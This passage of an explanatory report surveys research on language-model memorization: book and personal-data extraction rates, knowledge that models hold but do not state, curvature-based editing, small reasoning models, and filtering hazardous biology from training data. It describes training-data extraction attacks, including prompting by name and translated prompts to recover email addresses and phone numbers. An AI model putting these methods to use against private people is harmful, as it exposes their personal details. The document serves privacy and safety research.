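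Repetition is the factor developers can control most directly, by removing duplicates before training. In models with 1.5 billion parameters, deduplication reduced the extraction rate from 3.6% to 1.2% for passages that had appeared fewer than 35 times. It didn't help with passages that had appeared hundreds of times, probably because it missed copies with small differences. The Hubble experiments showed that the effect of repetition also depends on the size of the training corpus.

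Text that appears in many sources is harder to keep out of a model, because deleting a book from the training data doesn't remove its best-known sentences from other pages. Microsoft did not train its Phi 4 model on whole copyrighted books, yet in the book study Cooper and colleagues extracted a few passages of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* from the model. These were quotations within the book, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama, which the model had almost certainly learned from other pages. The seven largest models they tested had all memorized the same two parts of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, both of which contain lines widely quoted online.

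More recent measurements generally confirm the effect of size. In the near-verbatim study, the number of extractable passages from *The Great Gatsby* rose from 240 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to 535 at 13 billion and 4,324 at 70 billion. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) compares models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters trained the same way. The smaller models memorized less. Exact extraction from them was too rare for a stable comparison, so the paper measures partial overlap instead. Nguyen and colleagues, whose larger models memorized random strings faster, offer a possible explanation. Attention heads, the parts of a network that draw on earlier tokens, learned reusable ways to represent partial contexts, which made each new string easier to store. They caution that the effect might be stronger or weaker with real text, because a model trained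 on it also has to learn the patterns of language.

Larger models usually memorize more, but differences in training can outweigh size. Carlini and colleagues extracted less of their test data from a 66-billion-parameter OPT model than from the smallest GPT-Neo model, which has 125 million parameters. OPT's developers had removed duplicates and used a somewhat different dataset, and the researchers couldn't tell which mattered. Among Llama models of similar size, later versions typically memorized more of a given book than earlier ones. *Shared Path* (2025) reports that the largest model in one multilingual family, mT5, memorized less than a smaller one, but its test outputs are only 15 tokens long, so some of the matches may be predictable text. Results for verbatim text may not hold for facts. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which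 fact memorization grew linearly with model size, much faster than the logarithmic growth Carlini and colleagues found for text.

How much text can be extracted also depends on how the model generates it. Diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and fill in several tokens at a time instead of writing from left to right. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that exact recovery became more likely when the model filled the blanks in more, smaller steps. With comparable prompts, diffusion models also leaked less personal information than left-to-right models.

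A longer prompt extracts more memorized text from the same model. Carlini and colleagues extracted 33% of their repetition-heavy sample from the 6-billion-parameter model with 50 tokens of prefix and 65% with 450. For *Beloved* and Llama 3.1 70B, coverage rose from about 12.5% with 50 tokens to nearly 80% with 800. The gains leveled off, and parts of several books could not be extracted at any length tested. Coverage of *Great Big Beautiful Life*, which was not in the training data, stayed at zero apart from its copyright notice, so the extra context wasn't simply letting the model guess the text. A coverage figure for a book therefore means little without the prefix length.

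### Famous books and average documents

The results for *Harry Potter* and *1984* are not typical of ordinary documents, because popular books are quoted and copied all over the internet. Cooper and colleagues extracted little or nothing beyond the copyright notice from *M. Butterfly* and *The Third Man* with any of the models, and most of the 200 books gave similar results. The average extraction rate for Llama 3.1 70B on randomly chosen passages from Books3 was only about 0.6%. Carlini and colleagues also estimated a low rate, at least 1%, for a random sample of their much smaller model's training data.

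A low average also doesn't show how much of a particular book a model has memorized. If all the books in Books3 were the same length, a rate of 0.6% could mean that the model had memorized all of about 1,200 books and nothing else, or about two pages of every book if each had 300 pages. Results vary widely by title, and a book's fame doesn't fully predict them. *The Alchemist*, which had 49.1% coverage, was one of the 100 books drawn at random, and Llama 3.1 70B memorized much more of some of Coates's books than of others. An author who wants to know whether a model contains a particular book has to have that book tested.

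## How much can be extracted about particular people

A phone number is much shorter than the passages in the book tests, and someone looking for one rarely has the page it came from. How much they can extract depends on what they already have. Luo and colleagues separate three situations. A user may have the text that came just before the detail in a training document and ask the model to continue it. A user may have only a person's name and ask for that person's number. Or a user may have nobody in mind and ask for some phone numbers.

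The risk depends on how someone prompts the model. Asking it to continue the original text mostly threatens people whose details have since been removed from the web, because anyone who has that text can usually read the details on the page it came from. Asking about someone by name requires no document, so it is the obvious route for a stalker or a prying employer. A general request can't target a particular person, but it could still expose strangers' details, which would suit a spammer.

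Tests that have a model continue a text can make leakage look substantial. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, gave the open Pythia models the text that preceded 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (which identify devices on the internet). The model with 6.9 billion parameters repeated 13.6% of them exactly, and the smallest, with 160 million, repeated 2.7%. These figures count every exact match, even if the preceding text gave away much of the address or number.

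### Taking the hints out of the prompt

The text before an email address often contains its owner's name and employer, so Luo and colleagues score how much of each detail the prompt already reveals:

cue = length of the longest run of characters shared by prompt and detail / length of the detail

They ignore capitals, spaces and punctuation, and for phone numbers they compare only the digits. For email addresses they leave out endings such as ".com", score the parts before and after the @ sign separately, and average the two scores, weighted by length. If someone uses their twelve-letter name as a Gmail address, the prompt "The email of", followed by the name, contains all twelve letters and the "mail" in "gmail". That is 16 of 17 characters, a cue of 0.94, and a model could fill in the rest without ever having seen the address.

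The researchers tested three multilingual models, with 560 million, 1.3 billion and 13 billion parameters. All three had trained on mC4, a public collection of web text, so they could check what was in the training data. They collected names from mC4 in 32 languages, along with the matching email addresses and phone numbers. To test continuation, they gave the models the 100 tokens before each detail. The table gives the results for the largest model before any correction for hints.

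| Route | What the percentage counts | Email addresses | Phone numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing the text | Details the model completed exactly | 1.08% | 0.23% |
| Asking by name | Prompts that produced the right detail | 0.06% | Below 0.01% |
| Asking for any example | Generated details that were real | 0.29% | 0.28% |

Most of these successes came from prompts that contained strong hints. In the continuation test, the average cue was 0.90 for the email addresses the model completed and 0.50 for those it missed. When the researchers counted only prompts with a cue below 0.5, the success rate fell almost to zero in every language. For phone numbers, many successes came from prompts that already contained a fax number or extension one or two digits different from the correct number.

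Asking by name mostly produced Gmail addresses built from the name. The few phone numbers it produced were all in Russian, and the digits of each were also in the person's email address, which the prompt included. General requests often produced shared addresses, such as those beginning "info@", and the other two routes had recovered none of the real details that these requests produced.

The most convincing evidence comes from 16,826 examples whose email addresses were not in the training data. At each level of cue, the model got about as many of these addresses right as it did with addresses it had trained on. Cooper and colleagues recommend the same comparison with unseen text for book passages. Eight membership inference tests also did little better than chance at identifying which passages containing email addresses the models had trained on.

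Still, the largest model completed an English phone number from a prompt that shared only a fifth of its digits, and the 1.3-billion-parameter model completed a Lithuanian one with no overlap. It's hard to see how a model could guess either number. When the cue is high, a correct answer is no evidence that the detail is in the weights, but it could still be there. In the tests that continued text or asked by name, the researchers took only the most probable output, which, as with books, misses details that repeated sampling could produce. They also did not test models fine-tuned on personal data.

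### The same prompts in translation

Another study seems to point the other way. *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (Nazare, Profico and colleagues, 2026) used English web pages containing 4,695 email addresses, 9,005 Twitter handles and 3,000 phone numbers. The researchers gave seven models the 200 tokens before each detail, in English and then in French, German, Italian and Spanish translation. A search for 600 of the translated passages found no exact copies online, so the translations were probably not in the models' training data. The table shows how many details two of the models completed correctly.

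| Model | Detail | English original | French translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | Twitter handles | 1,020 | 426 |
| GPT-J 6B | Email addresses | 726 | 121 |
| GPT-J 6B | Phone numbers | 495 | 18 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Twitter handles | 548 | 492 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Email addresses | 329 | 195 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Phone numbers | 388 | 111 |

Nazare and colleagues conclude that prompts in other languages can extract details a model memorized in English, and that multilingual training makes this easier. But they describe no control for hints, and most hints survive translation because people's names, company names and digits look the same in French. Llama could have memorized the 492 handles, guessed them, or done some of both.

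GPT-J's phone numbers are better evidence of memorization because the model failed to produce most of them when the prompts were translated into French. If it had been adapting a nearly identical fax number in the prompt, that number would have helped just as much in French. GPT-J still wrote a phone number in about half of the French tests, but it was right only 18 times, compared with 495 in English, so most of the English successes probably depended on the exact wording of the page. Some of the loss may reflect weaker French, since GPT-J trained mainly on English. Rewording the prompts in English also cut the number of handles and email addresses recovered to between a quarter and a third of the original number. Someone without the original page would have trouble reproducing these results.

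The two studies also differ greatly in how much they recovered before any correction. Both tested GPT-J. In Luo and colleagues' study, which used emails from the energy company Enron, the model completed 0.95% of the addresses. In the translation study, it completed about 15% in English. The difference must come from the documents or the prompts. Repetition may explain it, because many websites print the same contact details at the foot of every page.

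It is also unclear whether models leak more in some languages than in others. Mishra, Boutet and Magnana (2025), in *The Model's Language Matters*, fine-tuned small models on medical sentences and prompted them with five words at a time. The Italian model reproduced more than 8,000 distinct stretches of training text, the Spanish one more than 6,000, the French one about 1,200 and the English one fewer than 1,000. The researchers attribute this gap to the structure of the languages. But they started from a different pretrained model for each language, which could also account for the gap, and they counted medical text in general, not details about people. Luo and colleagues found no consistent relationship between leakage and the amount of training text in a language.

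### Facts a model holds but doesn't state

A model may still hold personal details even when attempts to extract them rarely succeed. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between holding a fact and stating it in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models.

To test whether a model holds, or "encodes", a fact, the researchers give it the article's text up to the answer and have it complete the sentence. In a second version, a direct question replaces the last sentence. The model counts as encoding the fact if it succeeds on either test. To count as knowing the fact, it must answer four questions without the article, two in the original direction (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two in reverse (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?). The model answers each question eight times and must be right more than half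 the time.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% of them when they had to answer immediately. Letting the models think by generating intermediate text before answering reduced the failures to 11–12%. In Google's open Gemma 3 models, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while failures to recall encoded facts became more common.

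Obscure facts were nearly as likely to be in the weights as famous ones, but they were harder to recall. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from the least-visited fifth of the articles and 99.5% from the most-visited fifth. Of the facts it encoded, it could immediately recall 63.3% of the obscure ones and 84.6% of the famous ones. Reverse questions were also harder for most models, but the difficulty disappeared when the models could pick the answer from a list.

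The encoding test is a form of continuation, so models may have passed some of it by guessing well. The researchers excluded answers that looked guessable from the article, but they did not score hints as Luo and colleagues did, so the 95–98% may be somewhat high. Guessing is less likely to explain the effect of thinking. In models designed for thinking, it recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that the models could not state immediately, but at most 20% of the facts that failed the encoding test.

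*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) shows how this gap develops during training. The researchers fine-tuned eight open models on 150 invented facts, each in ten phrasings, and repeatedly tested whether the models could state a fact and whether they could tell a right answer from a wrong one. Every model learned to recognize right answers before it could state them. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the models' ability to state the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to recognize them declined slowly and settled at a higher level. When the researchers retrained models on a changed answer, the models stated only the new answer but accepted both the old and the new one as correct.

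The researchers found the same sequence in commercial models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, when they asked about share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither state nor recognize the answer for the least-covered events, could only recognize it for events with somewhat more coverage, and could do both for events with still more.

Recognition may be enough to harm a private person. Someone with a short list of towns where the person might live could ask the model about each one. A developer who corrects an old address by training the model on the new one might also leave the old address recognizable.

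The direction of the question can matter for people too. Wei and colleagues inserted chat logs into training data under random usernames, with each speaker playing a described character. Given a username and ten character descriptions, the models picked the right description at about the rate of chance. Given a description and ten usernames, the best model picked the right username 34% of the time for chats that had appeared 64 times. A wrong or missing answer is therefore weak evidence that a model has memorized nothing about someone. Before concluding that, a tester would have to supply the original context, reverse the question, offer choices and let the model think.

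### Thousands of mentions or only two

Models recall facts best about people who appear often in the training data. *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) tested eight models on 50 attributes of 100 famous people, with 100 invented names as a control. When the large commercial models gave a famous person's native language or date of birth, their accuracy was usually above 90%. Answers about net worth or step-parents were usually wrong. The models' answers were also much more consistent for the famous people than for the invented names, but consistent answers weren't always accurate. For example, several models repeatedly gave people's handedness as "ambidextrous".

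There is less evidence on how recall changes as mentions fall from thousands to a handful. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) uses citation counts as a stand-in for mentions and tests how accurately a model reproduces the bibliographic details of 100 academic papers. The model scored about 72% higher on papers with more than the median 818 citations than on the rest. But even the less-cited half may include papers with hundreds of mentions, far more than most private people have.

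Wei and colleagues inserted biographies into the training data of an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, then measured how well a simple membership test separated them from biographies the model never saw. The score is the chance that the test ranks a random inserted biography above a random unseen one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. It was 0.54 for biographies that appeared once, 0.65 for four copies, 0.90 for sixteen and 1.00 for sixty-four.

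A model needs more repetition to state a detail than to retain a trace of it. In the same-sized model trained on 100 billion tokens, sixteen copies of a biography were enough for almost perfect recovery when the prompt contained most of the text, but recovery was much less successful when the prompt contained only the name. A question that gives only a name is therefore fairly unlikely to extract details about someone mentioned once or twice in a large corpus. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, adds that models tend to blur rarely mentioned people into groups, which makes their individual details harder to reconstruct.

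The number of mentions matters more than fame, though. A plumber is a private person, but if his phone number is at the foot of 300 web pages, it is heavily repeated in the training data. Larger models also need fewer repetitions to memorize a text, so protection that depends on rarity may weaken as models grow.

One result appears to contradict this, but it is better evidence of what a model can work out about a stranger than of what it has stored. When Staufer and Morehouse tested GPT-4o on ordinary EU residents, it gave 11 of the 50 attributes with at least 60% accuracy, including gender, hair color, eye color, languages spoken and sexual orientation. A model could infer most of these from a name or get them right by giving the most common answer. The test also provides a hint, because it asks the model to complete a fragment of the answer and tries the first two letters of the true one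 alongside 20 random pairs. For eye color, "bl" leaves few possibilities besides blue. The researchers compare each answer with what the model says about an unnamed person, which removes some guesses based on what is common but can't remove guesses based on the name.

### Details a model works out

A correct guess can harm a person as much as a memorized detail. A stranger can use a working email address whether the model stored it or assembled it from a name and the usual format. Staufer defines personal data in a model as any link between a person, an attribute and a value that someone can recover from the model, which is close to the legal test for anonymity discussed later. The definition also requires the model to have learned the link, so it covers a stored address but not an assembled one.

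Removing stored facts doesn't affect this kind of guess. Luo and colleagues' models did as well on email addresses they had never trained on as on those they had, so deleting every address from the weights would probably have hardly changed the results of their high-cue tests.

Some deductions rely on other stored facts about the person. If a model infers someone's home town from their school and football club, removing those two facts might prevent it, provided nothing else in the weights points to the same town. Other deductions draw on what the user types. Staufer notes that models can infer demographic attributes from a text's word choice, phrasing and topics. In these cases, the model may have no stored facts about the writer to remove. The developer could have the model refuse to make such guesses, but the patterns behind them are part of its general knowledge of language, which it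 also needs to tell a formal letter from a text message.

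## Whether reasoning depends on stored facts

A developer has no reason to expect that deleting one person's phone number from a model will make it worse at algebra. Deleting whole categories of facts is riskier, because the same weights hold both the facts and the reasoning. How much a developer can delete without harming the model's reasoning depends on how much that reasoning draws on the facts.

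### The cognitive core

In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years, proposed removing much of a model's knowledge and keeping a "cognitive core" that has problem-solving strategies but looks facts up. He said in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy* that pretraining does two unrelated things, giving the model knowledge and developing general procedures for solving problems. He suspects that the knowledge does harm, because models rely on it too much and then do badly on tasks unlike anything on the internet. People are bad at memorizing text, and he thinks this forces them to look for patterns instead. He guesses that a very good cognitive core might need only a billion parameters.

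The most serious objection is that models may have no reasoning core separate from what they memorize. A model might reason by combining many remembered examples and narrow rules, each useful in only a few situations, so removing the examples would remove the skill. The earlier finding that memorized rare examples help models handle new combinations is some evidence for this. Zvi Mowshowitz raises a different objection in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, saying that a version of himself with the same intelligence but far less knowledge would in practice be "kind of dumb".

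Karpathy partly agrees. He would leave the model a basic curriculum of knowledge and drop only the esoteric facts, since a model that had to look everything up couldn't think in its head. The disagreement is about how much knowledge reasoning needs, and an experiment can test that. If reasoning is largely separate from memorization, a developer should be able to disable the parts of a model that hold memorized text without making it worse at logic.

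### Finding memorization in the shape of the loss

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, ran something close to this experiment at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Their method relies on the loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces. Curvature describes how sharply the loss rises when someone nudges the weights in a particular direction, where a direction is a fixed combination of changes to many weights at once. In a trained model the slope is close to zero, so a nudge of size ε in direction u raises the loss by about

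½ ε² × uᵀHu

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, and uᵀHu is the curvature in direction u. A small change to the weights in that direction raises the loss a lot if the curvature is high and hardly affects it if the curvature is near zero.

For a single memorized passage, some directions have very high curvature, because reciting the passage depends on precise weight values. But these directions differ from one passage to the next. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1 for each of 1,000 texts, while another has a curvature of 100 for one memorized text and 0 for the rest. Averaged over all the texts, the first direction has a curvature of 1 and the second only 0.1. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* explains that directions with high curvature for one memorized passage therefore look flat on average, and that a flat direction is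 one few texts use. This lets researchers look for memorization without a list of what the model has memorized.

The Hessian of a model with 7 billion parameters would have 7 billion rows and as many columns, so Merullo and colleagues use an approximation called K-FAC. Each layer of the network multiplies incoming numbers, a, by a matrix of weights, W. The researchers ran about 20 million tokens of text through the open model OLMo 2 7B and recorded a along with the gradients g, which measure how the loss responds to the layer's outputs. They then approximate the curvature for W as

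F ≈ E[ggᵀ] ⊗ E[aaᵀ]

where E is an average over the tokens and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one table by every entry of the other. The first table breaks down into output directions with strengths λᵢ, and the second into input directions with strengths μⱼ. The curvature for a pair of directions is λᵢμⱼ. It is high when text often sends strong signals along the input direction and the loss is sensitive to the output direction.

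To edit the model, the researchers wrote W as a sum of components, one for each pair. They ranked the components by λᵢμⱼ, kept the highest-ranked ones until they reached 60% of the total curvature, set the rest to zero, and converted the result back into ordinary weights. They did this to two matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25. The edit doesn't require a list of texts to forget, but the researchers used some known memorized passages to choose the layers and the 60% threshold.

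### What the edit removed and what it left

The table gives the accuracy of OLMo 2 7B before and after the edit. The recitation tests use only passages and quotations that the original model could complete word for word.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting training passages | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| Reciting historical quotations | 99.9% | 16.1% |
| Facts from memory (PopQA) | 80.7% | 59.8% |
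| Facts from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0% | 64.8% |
| TriviaQA with the relevant Wikipedia page supplied | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| Yes-or-no questions on a supplied passage (BoolQ) | 86.3% | 85.4% |
| School mathematics word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% |
| True-or-false logic expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% |
| Logical deduction with three objects | 56.4% | 60.8% |
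| Logical deduction with seven objects | 32.8% | 30.4% |

Recitation almost disappeared, while logic and reading held up well. The last three tests and the multistep arithmetic come from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 tasks. The average score on the full set fell by 2.4 points, mostly because of arithmetic and object counting. The other 25 tasks lost about one point on average, though some lost more, such as 8 points on following navigation instructions. The model also got worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity, roughly the number of tokens it is choosing between at each step, rose by 20%.

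This only partly supports Karpathy's view, because the edited model still had most of its facts. It kept 74–86% of its original accuracy on questions answered from memory. Accuracy on common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, barely changed, whereas accuracy on companies' chief executives, among the rarest kinds tested, fell by 78% of its original value. Reasoning probably uses the common facts most. The experiment therefore shows that the model can do these logic tasks without the flattest directions in three layers, but not that it can do them without facts.

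It is also unclear how well the curvature theory explains why the edit suppresses recitation. A cruder edit, which drops the weakest components of the matrices without using any text, reduced recitation to 3.0% for training passages and 17.5% for quotations. The unedited model provides better evidence for the theory. At layer 22, memorized passages activated the flattest half of the directions 23% more strongly than other text did, while other text activated the steepest tenth 26% more strongly than memorized passages did.

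The clearest separation came from an image classifier. The researchers gave 10% of its training pictures random labels, which a model can get right only by memorizing them. After a similar edit, the model reproduced 3.5% of the wrong labels, down from 81.6%. It gave the true label for 66.5% of those pictures, up from 10.5%, and its accuracy on new pictures rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. Forgetting helped here, as Karpathy would expect, but random labels are pure noise, unlike a fact about a company's chief executive.

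### Why arithmetic suffers

One GSM8K problem involves finding how many sheep three cities have together. The edited model used the same reasoning as the original and correctly found that the cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but it gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Errors like this suggest that much of the drop in mathematics scores comes from calculation errors. On MMLU-Pro, a harder exam, the model's mathematics score fell by about a third, while its computer science score stayed the same.

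The model may have memorized many sums. It may instead use narrow rules that each cover a small range of numbers, and Goodfire points to earlier research that found components of this kind. Or it may have a real method for addition that is precise, delicate and rarely needed in ordinary text. All three would place arithmetic in flat directions, because flatness reflects only how few texts use something. Merullo and colleagues say their results can't settle which explanation is right. Comparing common sums with rare ones after the edit might help, since accuracy on memorized sums should depend on how often they appeared in training.

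BalancedSubnet, an unlearning method that trains on a list of passages to forget, did much less damage to arithmetic than the edit that removed everything that looked like memorization. It reduced recitation of passages similar to those on the list to 6.0% and left the GSM8K score at 61.0%. However, the model still recited 60.0% of the historical quotations, which were not on the list, and it often produced nonsense such as "measure measure measure" where it would have recited a passage. So a developer can suppress chosen passages without losing much arithmetic, at least when the list covers them.

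### Strong reasoning in a small model

Researchers can build a model too small to hold much knowledge, instead of removing knowledge from an existing one. Xu, Liu and colleagues at the Chinese company Sina Weibo built such a model with 3 billion parameters (*VibeThinker-3B*, 2026). The table compares it with other models on a mathematics competition (AIME 2026), programming problems (LiveCodeBench v6) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond).

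| Model | Parameters | AIME 2026 | LiveCodeBench v6 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 94.3 | 80.2 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 84.0 | 62.0 | 76.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 94.2 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 93.3 | 85.0 | 87.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Not disclosed | 91.7 | 87.4 | 91.9 |

VibeThinker-3B has less than 1/200 of DeepSeek V3.2's parameters. It matches the larger model in mathematics and nearly matches it in programming, but trails it by 12 points on science. Xu and colleagues conclude that reasoning with checkable answers compresses into a small model, while broad knowledge needs many parameters.

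The science gap is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Qwen3.5-4B is almost as small as VibeThinker-3B and scored six points higher, so some of the gap must come from what the model trained on. GPQA also tests more than knowledge. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* that a science question may require a model to recall a fact and then reason from it, and the score doesn't show which step failed. A 3-billion-parameter model can also store many facts, with room for about 400 million dates of birth at 2 bits per parameter.

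### Strong reasoning from little text

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HRM-Text*, reduced the training text instead. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 40 billion distinct tokens, some of them repeated, for about $1,500. The model passes its internal state through the same layers several times before producing each token. The training data consisted only of instructions paired with responses, with no raw web pages, and the model was scored only on the responses.

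| Model | Parameters | Tokens processed in training | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM-Text | 1 billion | 0.06 trillion | 84.5 | 56.2 | 60.7 |
| Standard transformer, same data and method | 1 billion | 0.17 trillion | 75.1 | 48.4 | 53.2 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 9 trillion | 77.7 | 48.0 | 58.0 |
| Olmo 3 | 7 billion | 6 trillion | 75.5 | 40.0 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | 2 billion | 36 trillion | 53.0 | 34.2 | 64.5 |

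On the mathematics tests GSM8K and MATH, HRM-Text beat models that had trained on at least 100 times as much text. Its unusual design explains only part of this result, because a standard transformer trained in the same way did about as well as Llama 3.2 on both tests. The training method matters more. When the researchers trained the same transformer in the ordinary way, to predict the questions as well as the answers, it scored only 48.4 on GSM8K.

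HRM-Text is a better example of learning from little text than of reasoning with few facts. Its training data included a rewritten version of Wikipedia, and it scores higher than Llama 3.2 on MMLU.

### Help from larger models and familiar tasks

Both small models were trained with help that could explain part of their scores. VibeThinker-3B started from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a pretrained model, and was then trained on worked solutions from stronger models. When a new problem had no known answer, the researchers used the answer that most of the stronger models' attempts agreed on. HRM-Text was trained from scratch, but its mathematics data was largely synthetic answers.

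A model with broad knowledge may therefore be needed to generate the training data, even if the model trained on that data can do without most of that knowledge. This would be consistent with Karpathy's expectation that developers will train a cognitive core on the outputs of a much better model. It would matter to a developer who wants to keep the disputed material out of every model used in the process. Neither team trained a version of its model without the generated data, so how much that data helped is unknown.

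A second explanation is that VibeThinker-3B trained heavily on competition mathematics and programming, the same kinds of problem as the tests. Xu and colleagues removed training examples that overlapped with the test questions and entered the model in eight LeetCode programming contests from April and May 2026. It passed on 123 of 128 first submissions, one fewer than Gemini 3 Flash and one more than GPT-5.2. Those problems were new, so the model can't simply have memorized the solutions, but they were still the kind of problem it had trained on.

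HRM-Text was trained on several collections that turn existing language-processing datasets into instructions and answers, a format many tests share. Wang, Liu and colleagues checked the training data for test questions and found one worrying case, a reading test called DROP, where more than a third of the questions overlapped substantially with the training text. The model still scored 81.1 on the questions with no overlap, compared with 82.2 overall, so leaked questions explain very little of its performance. Familiarity with the format probably explains more, as the improvement from scoring only the responses suggests.

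### What lookup restores

Better reasoning can't supply a fact that the model has never seen. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked OLMo 2 models multiple-choice questions about facts in their training data and about later events. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, correctly answered 80–83% of the questions about its training data but only 44% of those about later events. The 44% figure is lower than it would otherwise be because the researchers had dropped any question about later events that the models could answer without the choices. A cognitive core would need to get such facts from somewhere else and use them properly.

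In *OCC-RAG*, Savkin, Goncharov and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to answer from supplied passages. The larger one, with 1.7 billion parameters, correctly answered 60.9% of HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from different passages. The standard Qwen3 model of the same size scored 47.7%, or 60.9% with thinking enabled, and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 70.9%. On MuSiQue, a harder test of the same kind, OCC-RAG scored 38.2% and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 49.7%. Supplying the facts helps a small model greatly, but a larger model is still better at combining them.

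OCC-RAG did better than the largest Qwen3 when the passages contradicted what the models had memorized. In one example, the text states that Charles de Gaulle was elected the first US president in 2022, and the question asks who the first president was. The model is supposed to answer "Charles de Gaulle". The researchers measure how often memory wins with

memorization ratio = P_o / (P_o + P_c)

where P_o is the share of answers that match the original, memorized fact and P_c is the share that match the supplied text. The ratio was 5.0% for OCC-RAG, 12.7% for the standard model of the same size and 11.5% for the 32-billion-parameter one. Savkin and colleagues built OCC-RAG on ordinary pretrained Qwen3 models, however, so the memorized facts may well still be in its weights. It has learned to ignore them when a passage is available. The tests also hand the model its passages, so they don't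 show whether it could find the right ones.

In *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (September 2026), Lee, Kang and colleagues examined when a model needs outside help. They stopped models partway through a problem and had them finish it eight times from there. If any attempt succeeded, more thinking could in principle solve the problem. If all eight failed, they treated the model as probably missing some knowledge. In those cases, a prompt to double-check helped only modestly and a hint from an unrelated problem hardly helped, but a relevant hint that didn't reveal the answer helped much more. The models got stuck this way more often in science than in mathematics. Smaller models also made less use of good hints, which is a problem for a core model that depends on them.

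The researchers then trained small Qwen3 models to reason first and ask larger models questions when stuck, a system they call FLYBY. The larger model sees only the question, not the problem, and the system rejects questions that copy too much of the problem. The table shows how often at least one of eight attempts was correct on 1,158 problems, chosen because Qwen3-4B solved them at most a quarter of the time.

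| System | Solved within eight attempts |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B alone | 21.2% |
| Qwen3-4B trained to search documents | 25.8% |
| FLYBY, 4 billion parameters | 46.0% |
| Qwen3-8B alone | 34.2% |
| FLYBY, 8 billion parameters | 51.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest model FLYBY could ask | 56.9% |

The 8-billion-parameter version gained most in chemistry, where its score rose from 46.0% to 81.3%. In research-level mathematics it rose from 10.7% to 19.0%.

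A larger model can supply reasoning as easily as facts, so these gains are an imprecise measure of how much performance looking up facts restores. Searching documents raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score by less than 5 points, compared with almost 25 for FLYBY. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to FLYBY's short, well-aimed answers. They may be right, since the search system returned much longer texts, but some of the difference could come from the larger model's reasoning. Also, if a developer keeps facts out of a small model and then connects it to a large one, the facts are still stored in the large model's weights.

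### Abilities that remain untested

The evidence that reasoning can be separated from stored facts is strongest for tasks that state everything the model needs and have answers a program can check. Performance on logic puzzles and reading questions held up after most recitation was removed, and a model with 3 billion parameters can do competition mathematics and programming. Arithmetic did not hold up under the curvature edit, although a calculator could do it instead. Nobody has measured how few facts the other tasks need, because every model in these experiments kept many.

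Many common uses of models are less like these tests. Drafting a contract, diagnosing a patient or planning a long project depends on noticing that something is missing or odd, and it is hard to look up a fact without first suspecting that it matters. Mowshowitz's objection is strongest for these uses, and none of these experiments addresses it. Goodfire also says its researchers have yet to test the curvature edit on some abilities, including advanced mathematics that relies more on reasoning than calculation.

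A developer who wants to leave out private people's addresses or the text of certain novels has to show only that the model can still reason without that material. The model can keep its geography, chemistry and common sense, so it doesn't need to be a cognitive core.

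## Keeping facts out by changing the training data or the training rule

The most direct way to keep material out of a model is never to train on it. Data filtering removes or masks chosen material before or during pretraining. A developer who has no list of what to remove can instead change the training rule so that no single document has much effect on the weights. Neither approach helps with a removal request that arrives after pretraining, unless the developer retrains the model.

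### Filtering whole documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering training data to remove biology that might help someone make a weapon. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some on all the data and others on filtered versions.

Their filter has two stages. The first checks each document for suspicious terms, such as "pathogen", from a list that another language model compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, stay in the training data without further checks. The second stage runs the other 8% through a classifier, a small model that sorts text into categories, and removes the documents it labels as dangerous biology rather than biology in general. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

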